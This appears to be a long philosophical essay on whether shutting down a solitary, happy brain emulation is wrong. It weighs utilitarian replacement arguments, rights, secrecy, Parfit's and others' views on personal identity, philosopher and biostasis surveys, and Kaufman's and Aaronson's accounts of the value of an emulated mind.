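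McMahan thinks there is some reason to create happy people, but a weaker one than the reason to benefit someone who has an interest in living. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating someone who will live to 60. Both acts make 60 years of life possible, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do them. If he is right, the table should not treat A's 50 units and B's 50 units as equal.

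But McMahan recognises that giving extra weight to the recluse's welfare isn't enough to rule out replacement. Suppose we count A's welfare ten times as heavily as that of people who don't exist yet. A's 50 units then count as 500, but nine new people with 60 units each have 540. If engineers found a way to run nine people on hardware that once ran one, the new people's welfare would outweigh A's. McMahan concludes that utilitarians can't rule out replacing people, and that we need moral constraints on killing as well.

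### Objections that do not depend on totals

The simplest objection to deleting the recluse is that they want to live. For Glover, this wish counts directly, even if an outsider correctly judges that a replacement would be happier. Preference utilitarians also count the wish, but only as one preference among many. R. G. Frey challenged Singer on this point in the 2011 discussion, asking what would happen if millions of people intensely wanted someone dead. Singer replied that every desire counts at the most basic level, including a sadist's, but he thought that a good moral and legal system would give sadistic desires no weight in everyday decisions.

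A hedonistic utilitarian gives the recluse's wish no independent weight. The wish may be evidence that the recluse is happy, and overriding it might distress them if they knew, but in an instant shutdown they never know. If B would have 60 units, the recluse's refusal does not change the sum. Many people will think that a theory with this implication is wrong about what a refusal is.

Another objection is that the recluse has a right not to be killed. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense and Rights* (1976) describes an attacker lying helpless beside his tank with two broken ankles. His intended victim is a transplant surgeon, and the attacker's organs could save five people. If the attacker had lost his right not to be killed and had only utilitarian considerations to protect him, it would be hard to say why the surgeon shouldn't cut him up. If even he keeps some protection, the recluse,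 who has attacked nobody, should have at least as much against an owner who wants to start five new people. McMahan's constraints on killing work in a similar way, though he thinks extreme circumstances could override them.

Utilitarians usually answer that rights are useful rules. People are happier if they feel safe, and people who want to kill someone are bad at judging the consequences fairly. So an operator should normally respect the recluse's right to life without calculating the consequences. But this makes the right depend on how the rule affects everyone, which isn't what people usually mean by a right. It also makes the right look weakest when breaking the rule would stay secret.

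A third objection appeals to respect. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and someone who replaces one person with another to raise the total seems to treat both as containers for happiness. John Rawls made a related objection, which *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes: "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He thought utilitarians extend to a whole society the reasoning one person uses about their own life. I can sensibly give up a pleasant afternoon for a better evening, but the recluse won't be there to enjoy B's sixty units.

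Utilitarians can deny that they treat society as one big person by saying that they care about each individual separately and add up the results only because everyone matters. Singer also asks why, if we want what is best, we should honour the beings who exist rather than create more beings who would have good lives. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against*, J. J. C. Smart objects that the rules of duty-based ethics must sometimes require avoidable misery.

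Smart's point is strong against a rule that forbids killing one person to save five, because five people die if we follow it. It is much weaker against a rule that forbids replacing the recluse, because nobody dies or suffers if the operator leaves the recluse alone and never starts B. Replacement is therefore a harder case for utilitarians than the transplant, since they can't point to anyone who is harmed when the recluse is spared.

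Ebert raises a different worry, about which benefits should count. He imagines a Roman emperor who has lions kill a slave to entertain a crowd. The philosopher R. M. Hare answered examples of this kind by saying that utilitarians would condemn the emperor, because he could have put on chariot races or football instead. Ebert accepts this verdict but complains that the crowd's enjoyment still counts as a reason to kill the slave, even though other reasons outweigh it. By the same logic, the spreadsheet's single unit is a reason to delete the recluse. A utilitarian may find this harmless, since 50 units easily outweigh one, but Ebert thinks such a small benefit shouldn't count at all.

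### Could anyone rely on secrecy?

Many utilitarians doubt that a secret killing ever really does the most good. H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who prevents a series of lynchings by framing an innocent man. T. L. S. Sprigge, and later Smart and Hare, asked how the sheriff could know that nobody would discover the truth, or that the lynchings wouldn't stop anyway. The harm to the innocent man is certain, but the benefits are mostly guesswork. Hare added that people tend to "cook" their moral reasoning to suit themselves, which makes an operator who wants the recluse's hardware a poor judge of whether the recluse should lose it.

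Secrecy would be hard to guarantee in a data centre too. A colleague might notice the missing process, or an auditor might ask why there is suddenly room for a new one. Suppose that replacing A with a happier B gains 10 units, but that a thousand emulated people would each lose one unit to worry if they found out. A 1% chance of discovery is enough to cancel the gain (0.01 × 1,000 = 10). If operators did this a hundred times, each with an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one being discovered would be about 63%. A practice would presumably frighten people more than a single killing.

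Emulated people might start protecting themselves without ever discovering a killing. Sidgwick thought that secret exceptions would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians, because each person would expect the others to reason the same way. If emulated people knew that operators were utilitarians, they could work out that solitary people were the safest to delete. They might start writing to strangers every week so that someone would miss them. Anyone who lived like Kaufman's recluse would then be taking a serious risk.

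This is a good argument against allowing operators to carry out secret shutdowns, but a weaker one against a single shutdown that nobody ever discovers or suspects. Ebert makes a similar point in reply to Sprigge, Smart and Hare, arguing that if the sheriff really knew that framing the man would have the best results, classical utilitarianism would require it. Smart admitted that he wasn't happy about this implication. Rule utilitarians, among whom La Vie des idées counts Glover, judge acts by the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally followed them. People could hardly follow a rule permitting secret deletions for long without others finding out, so a rule utilitarian can condemn even a deletion that stays secret. But an act utilitarian will ask why anyone should follow the rule when breaking it does more good.

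Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept the act utilitarian conclusion. In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), they defend Sidgwick's claim that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. They argue that this helps explain how we can have good reason to accept a theory while disapproving of some of the acts it permits. Sidgwick had already said that it might be best for one person to do an act and for everyone else to blame them for it. Similarly, our reaction to the recluse's deletion might be useful because people who have it are less likely to kill, even if this particular deletion were right. But we would also expect people to react this way if the deletion were wrong, so we can't tell from the reaction's usefulness whether the deletion is right.

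Bernard Williams had condemned Sidgwick's position as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, which suggests a ruling class that acts on a doctrine it hides from the people it rules. De Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledge that their view also conflicts with the idea of morality found in Kant, Rawls, Bernard Gert, Brad Hooker and T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon, for example, connects right and wrong with principles that people could justify to one another. An operator who relies on secrecy can't justify the shutdown to the recluse beforehand without giving up the secrecy, and can't do so afterwards because the recluse is gone.

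## Whether personal identity decides the matter, from Parfit to the uploading debate

The proposer could avoid the arithmetic by saying that the person everyone is worried about already died, either in the accident or on the scanning table, and that the program only resembles them. On this view, turning the program off kills no one, because nobody can die twice.

Whether the victim survived depends on what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Two people can be exactly alike without being the same person. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. An emulation could likewise share all of the victim's memories and habits and yet be somebody else.

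### Animals, memories and the teletransporter

The philosopher Eric Olson defends animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism. An organism can outlive its mind, as when someone falls into a permanent vegetative state, but it can't turn into a program. If animalism is true and the victim's body died, the victim no longer exists.

The main rival view goes back to John Locke, who held that memory makes me the same person as the child whose experiences I remember. Bishop Butler objected that this is circular, because I can only remember experiences that were mine. Parfit (1984) avoids the objection in *Reasons and Persons* by defining a wider notion, quasi-memory. I have an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if I seem to remember it, someone did have it, and my apparent memory causally depends on it in the right way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces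 into Jane's brain, and she seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, where she has never been. She quasi-remembers what Paul saw, but having a few of his memories doesn't make her Paul.

Parfit counts memory as strongly connected if each day contains at least half as many direct memory connections as a day in most actual lives. Overlapping chains of strong connectedness make up continuity. He calls psychological connectedness or continuity Relation R, and it includes intentions and character as well as memory. On this view, the recluse could forget the victim's whole childhood and still be the same person, as long as an unbroken chain led back to it.

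Parfit tests these views with an imaginary machine called the teletransporter. A scanner on Earth destroys the traveller's brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. It sends the recording by radio to Mars, where a replicator builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. If psychological continuity is enough for survival, the traveller survives the trip, but if we are animals, the traveller has died and the duplicate is a new person.

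In a later version, which Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, the scanner no longer destroys the traveller's brain and body, but it damages his heart. He remains on Earth and will die of a heart attack in a few days, while the replica on Mars has forty years to live. The two can talk to each other, and when the traveller pinches himself the replica feels nothing, so it seems clear that they are two people. Yet the replica has the same psychological links to the traveller's past as in the first story, where it was tempting to say that the traveller had arrived.

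If surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into two different bodies, and each half carried on that person's memories and character, the original person could not be identical to both, because the two are not identical to each other. Nothing favours one over the other, so Parfit thinks the original person is neither of them. But if only one half had come through the operation, we would say that the patient had survived. It is hard to believe that the outcome becomes as bad as death because the other half came through too.

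Parfit concludes from cases like this that what matters is Relation R, not personal identity. Relation R matters whatever causes it, even when it links one person to two others. Identity is just Relation R when it holds one-to-one. He also thinks that "Am I about to die?" is sometimes an empty question, because even if we knew everything about the brain, the body and the psychological links, there would be no further fact to find out.

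### Applying the theories to uploading

Parfit didn't discuss emulation in that book, but others soon saw that his cases apply to it. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) argues that if a machine can be conscious and engineers can capture all the relevant information, moving a person into a computer raises no new problem of identity. Anyone who could survive a move from one human body to another could survive a move to a computer.

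Most of the students and friends Walker asked said they wouldn't step into the teletransporter. He thinks this is partly because it would save them only three weeks on a spaceship, so he offers a case with higher stakes, in which you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours that will destroy many of your memories and damage your intelligence. Aliens offer to make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Most people he asked chose the replica, and he stipulates that they are choosing for purely selfish reasons. An animalist can reply that anyone who chooses the replica selfishly has made a mistake, and Walker accepts that he won't convince some of his opponents.

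Walker's own solution uses the distinction between types and tokens. A page may contain twenty tokens of the word "the", all of one type. He thinks the bodily view is right about person-tokens and the psychological view is right about person-types. On this view, the token dies in destructive uploading but the type continues, as *Hamlet* has outlasted Shakespeare's manuscript.

Chalmers finds the question much harder to settle and gives an argument for each side. Suppose technicians upload Dave without harming him, leaving BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is not. If so, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's body could have made DigiDave into Dave. On the other side, suppose technicians replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month for 100 months. No single replacement seems to kill him. The same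 process could take hours, then minutes, then seconds, and an instant replacement of the whole brain looks like the limit of the series.

Chalmers leans towards thinking that people survive uploading, but he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind and considers the gradual kind safest. The accident victim had no gradual option. Kaufman doesn't tell us what happened to the preserved brain, which might also matter. Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma. If the victim's brain is still intact in a freezer, someone who thinks the recluse isn't the victim can't be sure the victim is gone for good.

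In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) rejects the step from gradual to instant replacement. He argues that replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit is different from faxing it. Uploading, like faxing, sends information to a separate receiver, which makes a duplicate. A novel can survive in a duplicate after its original pages are burned, but a painting can't. Goldwater concludes that people can survive uploading only if they are abstract objects that can have many instances, as a novel can have many copies. He takes no position on whether people are abstract objects. Olson thinks they can't be, because abstract objects don't do anything. Goldwater suggests in reply that the physical things embodying them do.

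I find Goldwater's condition persuasive if survival means strict identity, but I am much less sure that strict identity is what a person facing the scanner should care about, and Parfit would say it isn't.

### Whether turning off the machine kills someone else

Suppose that the pessimists are right and the victim died. The proposer's argument then goes like this:

1. The accident victim died before the emulation started.
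2. So the emulated person is not the accident victim.
3. So turning off the emulation kills nobody.

The third step doesn't follow. Kaufman stipulates that there is a person in the computer, and if this person isn't the victim, then it is someone else who also has a life to lose. Killing a man who has a twin is still wrong even though he isn't the twin. Whether the person in the computer is the victim only determines who would be killed. To show that shutting down the machine would kill no one, the proposer has to argue that it contains no person at all, which is mostly a question about consciousness.

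People who doubt that an upload is the original person don't usually claim that the upload is nobody. Chalmers says that DigiDave "presumably has some rights", even if Dave's house and friends belong to BioDave. Animalism doesn't support the proposer either, because it is a view about what we are and leaves open whether there could be people who aren't animals.

In Walker's example, McCoy murders Hatfield and then steps into a machine that destroys his body and builds a replica. If the courts adopted the bodily view, they would have to say that McCoy was dead and that the replica, McCoyson, was born after the crime and couldn't be guilty of it. Walker thinks this would encourage murder and that society therefore has a reason to adopt the psychological view. His argument may show only which rule is useful, since a false view of identity could have good effects. But even on the bodily view,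 McCoyson is plainly a person, and somebody who shot him the next day would be guilty of another murder.

On the deprivation account, the loss is the same whether the recluse is the victim or a new person. Say the victim had 29 good years before the accident, the emulation has run for one good year, and 40 more lie ahead. If the recluse is the victim, they lose 70 − 30 = 40 good years by being deleted. If the recluse is a new person, they lose 41 − 1 = 40. Some people will think the death is worse if the recluse is a new person, because they have had only one year of life and the other 29 years they seem to remember belonged to someone else.

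Identity does matter to other claims. The accident victim might have agreed before the scan to give the machine back after fifty years. If the recluse is the same person, they break their word by refusing to leave. If the recluse is a new person, they never agreed to anything, and it is doubtful that a dead stranger could sign away their life. The agreement therefore supports the proposer's case better if the victim survived as the recluse.

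Even if a person is a type or an abstract object, the recluse has a life only while something embodies them. An abstract pattern that nothing is running has no experiences and can't carry on exploring its introversion. Walker's and Goldwater's comparisons with literature might suggest another defence, that deletion can't destroy a person any more than burning a book destroys the story, but the same reasoning would mean that a bullet can't destroy a person either.

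### If nobody lasts from one moment to the next

The objection has a stronger form that does not depend on the scan. An emulation runs in steps, each of which computes a new state from the previous one. The proposer could claim that every step creates a new being, who inherits the memories of the last and ceases to exist an instant later. On that view, deletion doesn't cut anyone's life short, because the being who exists now was about to end anyway. The operator only prevents more beings from starting.

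The recluse couldn't refute this by introspection. Parfit, drawing on Locke and Kant, points out that a series of souls could pass memories along "like a baton in a relay race" without any of them noticing. He also imagines thinking "Snow is falling" just before pressing the teletransporter's button. His replica wakes on Mars, thinks "So it must be cold", and falsely believes that one thinker had both thoughts. The recluse could be in the replica's position thousands of times a second without noticing.

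But so could anyone with a brain. Parfit used these examples to argue that we have no reason to believe in a separate self behind our experiences, not that new people constantly replace us. Chalmers points out that if replacing a single neuron could kill someone, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing us all without our knowing.

Walker imagines a similar case in which alien machines vaporise people's bodies every night while they sleep and put exact duplicates in their beds, to protect them from lethal radiation. If bodily continuity is necessary for survival, then nobody in this world is more than a day old. Walker doubts that anyone who found out would disown their children or hand back their driving licence.

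If a different person woke up each morning, killing would look very strange. Someone stabbed at noon would lose only the hours until bedtime. If new people replaced us every second, a murderer would deprive the victim of less than a second of life and prevent a long line of successors from existing. Nobody could justly punish the murderer, who would no longer exist by the time the police arrived. Whoever proposed shutting down the emulation would also no longer exist by the time the hardware was free.

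The proposer might answer that brains persist and programs don't, because a brain keeps nearly all its matter from one second to the next, whereas a program's current state overwrites the last. But the computer also keeps nearly all its matter, and each state of the emulation causes the next, as brain states do. Goldwater doesn't discuss this point, but his distinction between replacing parts and sending a fax seems to favour the recluse. A process that stays on one machine changes within a single object and transmits nothing to a separate receiver, whereas moving it to another machine overnight would be more like sending a fax. It would be odd if the recluse's survival depended on whether the data centre moved them to another machine, but that doesn't support the claim that they can't last for two steps.

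Another option is to accept that nobody persists, in brains or computers. Then either ordinary murder isn't wrong in the way we thought, or it is wrong even without a strictly persisting victim. The second is far easier to believe, because we are surer that it is wrong to shoot a healthy man than we are of any theory about what persists. The obvious explanation is then that the killer cuts off a chain of connected experiences that would otherwise have continued, and deleting the recluse does that too.

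Utilitarians who hold the total view don't need to settle the question of personal identity. If a shutdown prevents 40 units of welfare, the loss is the same whether those units would have belonged to one person or to a billion brief ones. The prior existence view, however, counts only beings who already exist. If none of those beings lasts, utilitarians who hold this view would have almost no grounds to object to any painless killing.

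### Whether Parfit's view makes death less bad

Parfit thought his attitude to dying had changed because he stopped believing that personal identity was important. He had felt as if he were moving faster each year through a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he changed his view, the walls disappeared, and he wrote that his death "seems to me less bad". If he is right, the proposer might claim that deletion is less serious than we feared.

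Wilkinson (2023), in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, notes that Parfit might mean either that it is rational to care less about death or that philosophical reflection in fact causes us to care less. The rational case depends partly on the idea that our links to our future selves vary in strength, so we have less reason to care about a distant and weakly connected future. It also depends on Parfit's redescription of his death as nothing more than the fact that, after a certain time, no experiences will be connected in certain ways to his present ones.

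Mark Johnston objected to this reasoning, arguing that identity could matter even if the facts it consists of don't matter by themselves. Otherwise nothing would matter, since everything consists of particles and no particle matters. Parfit replied that the link between identity and psychological continuity is conceptual, unlike the link between people and particles. Patrick Hummel then asked how a mere change of description could comfort anyone. Wilkinson suggests that people who think of their lives as a succession of selves might instead have more deaths to fear. He also reports some evidence that people who move towards a view like Parfit's don't necessarily become less anxious about death.

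The redescription seems to me to leave most of the loss in place. If no later experiences will have the right connections to the recluse's present ones, then the recluse loses forty good years, which is the harm according to the deprivation account. Parfit holds that Relation R is what matters, and deletion ends it. His view may make it less bad to lose years to which the recluse is only weakly linked, much as McMahan's does.

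Parfit's consolation also depends partly on what remains after a death. When Wilkinson applies it to the loss of a friend, what remains is memories of the friend's life, and thoughts and choices that the friend influenced. The recluse will leave much less behind. They have spoken to nobody since they withdrew, so anything they worked out in solitude will be lost. Parfit denies that the traveller's prospect in the Branch-Line Case is almost as bad as ordinary death, but in that case the replica lives on. If the recluse has no copy or backup, they lack that comfort too.

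Parfit's view still gives the proposer some support. If the boundaries between people are less deep than we thought, replacing the recluse with a happier person looks a little more like one person giving up a present good for a greater one later, and the objection about the separateness of persons loses some force. But Parfit also wrote that his change of view made him "more concerned about the lives of others". An operator who came to share his view would have more reason to care what happens to the recluse.

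### What philosophers and biostasis practitioners believe

In autumn 2020, an online survey asked professional philosophers, "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*, 2020). Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed the survey, and about 1,000 of them answered this question, which was not compulsory for everyone. Counting those who only leaned towards an answer, 54.2% chose death, 27.5% chose survival and 18.4% gave another answer.

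The same philosophers were more evenly split on the teletransporter, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival. Some of the difference may come from doubts that an emulation would be conscious, since the teletransporter produces a living human being. The uploading question doesn't separate those doubts from doubts about identity. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, opinions about the teletransporter largely followed theories of identity. Those with a psychological view favoured survival by 67% to 22%, and those with a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

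People who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, a field called biostasis, are much more optimistic. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 practitioners to answer a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. In one question, they asked respondents what they thought of "whole brain emulation as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done optimally. They asked anyone with no interest in biostasis for themselves to imagine how someone they knew who had signed up for it would answer.

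| Whether emulation would be revival and allow continuity of experience | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards thinking that it would | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards thinking that it would not | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18% |

With 22 respondents, one changed answer would move a result by almost five percentage points. McKenzie and colleagues also recruited through their own networks and a biostasis conference, and they expect practitioners to be more hopeful about the field than other scientists. They admit that "mostly" and "fully" should perhaps have been separate answers. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would remain enthusiastic, so the recluse's confidence that they survived the accident would be poor evidence that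 they did.

Neither survey included a question about shutting down an emulation. A philosopher who answered "death" was judging what happens to the person whose brain is replaced, and could consistently also hold that the emulation is a new person and that deleting it would be murder.

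## Value in itself or loss to others: Kaufman and Aaronson, 2012 and 2013

Kaufman started from the feeling that shutting down the recluse would be wrong. If it is wrong even though nobody outside could tell, he reasoned, then the computational process must be "valuable entirely for its own sake". He didn't discuss personal identity. A year later the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave almost the opposite explanation. He argued that deleting an emulated person would be wrong because everyone else would lose something they could never get back. The recluse is an awkward case for him, because everyone else was getting nothing from the recluse anyway.

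### Kaufman's inference

Kaufman's argument takes two sentences. It needs an extra premise to work, which is the third step here:

1. It would be wrong to turn off the isolated emulation.
2. Turning it off would have no bad effects on the rest of the world.
3. An act is wrong only if it has bad effects on the rest of the world or destroys something valuable for its own sake.
4. So the emulation is valuable for its own sake.

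The third step is doubtful. Suppose an operator secretly reads the recluse's private diary, tells nobody and soon forgets it. Many people would say this was wrong, though it affects the world no more than the shutdown would. The operator destroyed nothing, and it is more natural to say that the operator owed it to the recluse to stay away, as the recluse had asked, than to conclude that unread diaries are valuable for their own sake. The shutdown could be wrong for a similar reason, whatever value the program has.

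Suppose lightning, rather than the operator, destroys the machine and the only copy of the recluse with it. Nobody has wronged the recluse, but most people who share Kaufman's intuition would probably still think something bad had happened. So the badness doesn't lie only in how the operator behaves.

Even then, Kaufman's conclusion doesn't follow. The lightning is bad because it takes from the recluse another forty years of solitude that would have been good for them. Saying that the world is better for containing a process of this kind is a further claim. People who hold the prior existence view, and so see no reason to start a happy person on an idle machine, accept the first claim and reject the second. Kaufman's intuition fits their view as well as his own.

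### Moore's isolation test

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a more direct way to ask whether something is valuable for its own sake. We imagine it existing alone and ask whether it would be good that it existed. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one exist. Sidgwick had denied that it was rational to aim at beauty that nobody could ever contemplate.

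Kaufman does something similar by cutting the recluse off from everyone else. But his case still includes an operator, a request to be left alone and a life already under way, and any of these might explain why the shutdown seems wrong. Moore's version would compare an empty universe with one containing only a machine that runs one happy, solitary person, so it would involve no shutdown.

Anyone who thinks the first universe is better already agrees with Kaufman's conclusion and doesn't need his third step. But someone who thinks that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody would rank neither universe above the other, because the empty one contains nobody who is deprived of anything. They could still consistently think it wrong to delete the recluse once the recluse exists.

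Moore wouldn't have accepted this position. He argued that if I call something "my own good", I can only mean that it is good, without qualification, that I have it. If he was right, forty more years can't be good for the recluse unless it is also good that those years occur, and Kaufman's conclusion follows. But Moore's claim about what "good for" means is controversial, and Kaufman gives no argument for it.

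Moore might also have been lukewarm about this life. He thought that the enjoyment of beautiful objects and the pleasures of human company were by far the most valuable things we know of. The recluse has given up human company, but may still get plenty of enjoyment from beautiful objects.

### Value per dollar

Having concluded that the process is valuable, Kaufman asks whether some patterns simpler than a whole human emulation would be "much better in terms of value per dollar". He doesn't answer, and says only that he keeps running into strange questions when he tries to reduce his concept of value.

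This question puts the recluse at risk again. Suppose a year of the recluse's life costs $1,000 in machine time and counts as one unit of value. Engineers discover a simple process that costs ten cents a year to run and is worth a hundredth of a unit. For $1,000 they can run 10,000 of these processes, which are worth 100 units in total. The person who wanted the hardware for "something else" can now say they want it for something valuable entirely for its own sake.

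Singer faced a similar problem about replacing one person with a happier one, but here the replacement needn't be a person. The ten-cent process might have no plans, no memories and no idea that it exists. Kaufman began with a case in which sacrificing somebody for a better use of the hardware seemed wrong, but his explanation of the case makes the sacrifice easier to justify.

He hasn't contradicted himself, since he only asks the question. He could also resist the arithmetic by applying his own test to the process that needs little computing power. If a machine in a locked room were producing faint, steady contentment, turning it off because nobody would know wouldn't seem wrong in the way that deleting the recluse does, and it might not seem wrong at all. If our intuition about the recluse is evidence that the recluse has value, then our indifference here is evidence that the contentment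 has little or none.

However, this reply is only as reliable as our intuitions. We easily sympathise with an introvert who is finally enjoying some peace, but we find nothing to sympathise with in a faint glow. We are also bad at imagining quantities as large as 10,000.

Moore's work suggests another reply. He held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, so 10,000 glows might not be 10,000 times as good as one. Others have gone much further in debating whether repeating an experience adds value at all.

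Perhaps the best reply is that value per dollar is a guide to spending money, and we can't assume it is also a guide to killing. A health service may sensibly buy cheap vaccines before expensive operations, but it doesn't follow that a nurse may smother a patient because the bed costs too much. To explain the difference, though, Kaufman would have to say that people owe something to the recluse in particular, and he left this out when he moved from the wrong done to a person to the value of a process.

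### Aaronson on the last copy

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, a long essay on physics and free will, Aaronson (2013) explores the possibility that nobody could ever perfectly copy or predict a human brain, whereas anyone with access to a computer program can do both. This leads him to a moral objection that he thinks may be the most pressing of all. If trillions of emulated brains were running in the far future, would it be acceptable to "murder" one by deleting its file, just because it lacks the unpredictability that biological brains might have?

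Aaronson's answer starts from a general principle. He opposes any "irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts, perspectives, adaptations, or ideas", except perhaps by their owner. He considers the destruction worse if the thing is more valuable, took longer to create or is harder to replace. He thinks this principle explains what is wrong with murder, genocide, hunting a species to extinction and burning the Library of Alexandria.

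If someone deletes the last copy of an emulated person, the principle applies in full, and Aaronson says the law should treat it as murder. If other copies exist, someone can restore the deleted one from them, so deleting it "seems at worst like property damage".

The difference between humans and emulated people then depends on whether there is a spare copy. Aaronson's reasons for thinking that humans have none come from quantum physics. According to the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can duplicate an unknown quantum state. Aaronson conjectures that brains may amplify microscopic quantum details, which he calls freebits, until they affect what a person does. If so, an outsider couldn't learn these details without destroying the brain, and so couldn't copy it exactly. The outsider also couldn't predict the person's choices, or even give reliable odds for them, as physicists can for the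 decay of a radioactive atom. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning there is no agreed way to put probabilities on it.

Aaronson claims only that the idea makes sense and that future evidence could refute it, not that brains really work like this. If the evidence did refute it, and engineers learned to copy brains, his principle would apply to biological people too. Shooting someone who had made a full backup that morning would then be at worst like property damage, provided that someone could restore them. Few people will find this easy to accept, which suggests that shooting someone is wrong for reasons beyond the loss of information.

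Aaronson's principle does have a practical advantage, which he emphasises. It doesn't refer to what anyone experiences, so a court could apply it without first deciding whether emulated people are conscious. An operator can check whether a second copy exists much more easily than whether a program feels anything.

### What society would lose

Aaronson's reason for treating the deletion of a last copy as murder is that it "deprives the rest of society of a unique, irreplaceable store of knowledge and experiences", just as murdering a human would. But if the recluse will never speak to anyone again, the rest of society already has no access to this store, so deleting the recluse doesn't deprive anyone else of it.

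On this reasoning, killing a human hermit who would never have spoken to anyone again is no great loss either. Aaronson could sensibly reply that the law should protect everyone, regardless of what they would have contributed. But this is a reason for a general rule, and it doesn't explain what is bad about the hermit's death.

He could also reply that the recluse might come back. Kaufman says the recluse has cut off communication, and people who do that sometimes change their minds. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the recluse will return with ideas worth 500 units to other people. Society then loses ten units on average if the recluse is deleted (0.02 × 500). But this loss shrinks with the chance of a return and disappears if the recluse will certainly never come back, and the deletion doesn't seem any less wrong in that case.

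The possible return is also a reason to keep the recluse's file, but an operator could do that without letting the recluse live. If the operator paused the emulation and never restarted it, every thought and memory would still be on the disk, so none of them would be irreversibly lost. Researchers might learn more from the file than from someone who refuses to talk. If all that mattered was society's access to knowledge, there would be a case for seizing the recluse's memories. The recluse would still lose forty years of life, but under Aaronson's principle it is wrong only to destroy the thoughts someone already has, not to prevent them from having more.

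A more promising reply is that irreversible loss is bad whether or not anyone had access to what is lost. When Aaronson first states his principle, he doesn't mention society. Many people would regret the extinction of a deep-sea species even if nobody would ever have discovered it. Similarly, the loss of a mind full of unique thoughts might be bad in itself, whether or not anyone could have consulted it.

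This reply implies that deleting the recluse is wrong, but it brings Aaronson much closer to Kaufman, because he would now be saying that knowledge has value even if it is of no use to anyone else. They would still differ about uniqueness. Moore asked us to imagine a thing existing quite alone, which means ignoring whether there is another like it elsewhere. So starting a second recluse on another continent would not change any value that Moore's test could reveal. For Aaronson, it would remove most of the objection to deleting the first.

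He would also rank deaths in an unusual order. On the deprivation account, a 30-year-old recluse who would live 40 more good years loses much more by dying than a 69-year-old recluse who would live one more. By Aaronson's standard, the older recluse's death is probably worse, because it destroys thoughts and memories that took 69 years to build up. We judge the burning of an archive this way, but most people think it is worse to die at 30 than at 69.

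How a life feels to the person living it also doesn't matter under Aaronson's principle. Someone in constant pain may have knowledge as irreplaceable as that of someone who is delighted with their solitude. Kaufman made his recluse happy, and readers who would be less troubled by the shutdown of a miserable recluse are giving weight to how the life feels, which Aaronson's principle leaves out.

### Extra copies and Aaronson's later remarks

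Earlier in the same essay, Aaronson imagines a climber who makes several backups before a dangerous trip, returns unharmed and finds the backups an expensive nuisance. He asks whether destroying them would be murder, something more like suicide, or neither. He treats the question as a puzzle at that point, but his later principle implies that destroying the backups is a minor matter at most, because the climber still exists.

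The same principle has odd results when several copies are running. If an operator deletes ten identical copies one after another, the first nine deletions are like property damage and the tenth is murder, though the operator does the same thing each time. Or suppose two operators on different continents each have one copy, and both delete their copies at the same moment because each believes the other copy is safe. The person is gone, though neither operator knowingly did more than damage property.

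How Aaronson's principle applies also depends on what counts as another copy. Once two copies have led separate lives for decades, deleting either should be almost as wrong under his principle as deleting someone who has no copy. His comparison of deletion to property damage fits well only when the surviving copy contains nearly everything in the deleted one.

*Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the text of a later talk by Aaronson, goes further and considers the idea that a system can be conscious only if its workings involve irreversible physical changes. An emulation on an ordinary digital computer would probably fail this condition. Aaronson anticipates the objection that it would then be fine to kill or torture a program that was pleading for its life. He replies by asking what it means to "kill" a program that someone could restore from backup. An operator could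 even rewind the program and erase the torture. He writes that "only for irreversible systems are there moral acts with irreversible consequences."

Aaronson introduced the talk as entertainment and said he was exploring this view more from intellectual obligation than from conviction. It would be a weak defence of deleting the recluse. An operator can't restore the recluse from a backup that no one made, even if engineers could have made one last year. The remark about torture is also hard to accept unless the program was never conscious, because removing someone's memory of pain doesn't usually mean that they were never in pain. Aaronson's answer here depends on the question of consciousness, which he had been pleased to avoid in 2013.

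Aaronson also made a slightly different comparison in a passage that Exolymph quoted in June 2016. If there are ten copies of an AI program, he writes, "deleting five of the copies seems at most like assault", or some lesser offence. Assault is far less serious than murder, but it has a victim, whereas property damage wrongs only the owner. Otherwise his position seems to have changed little. In his notes for a debate with the physicist Roger Penrose, *Can computers become conscious?*, he says that almost all of the material comes from his earlier work, including the 2013 essay and the later talk.

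Sonya Mann, who wrote the Exolymph article, thought he had made a surprisingly simple mistake. She argued that if there were ten copies of her, each would be a self-aware mind with its own fierce desire to survive, and killing five of them would obviously be wrong. One reader answered that making a copy and deleting the original a second later is equivalent to forgetting the last second. Another suggested that people might be much more willing to die if they knew a copy would survive.

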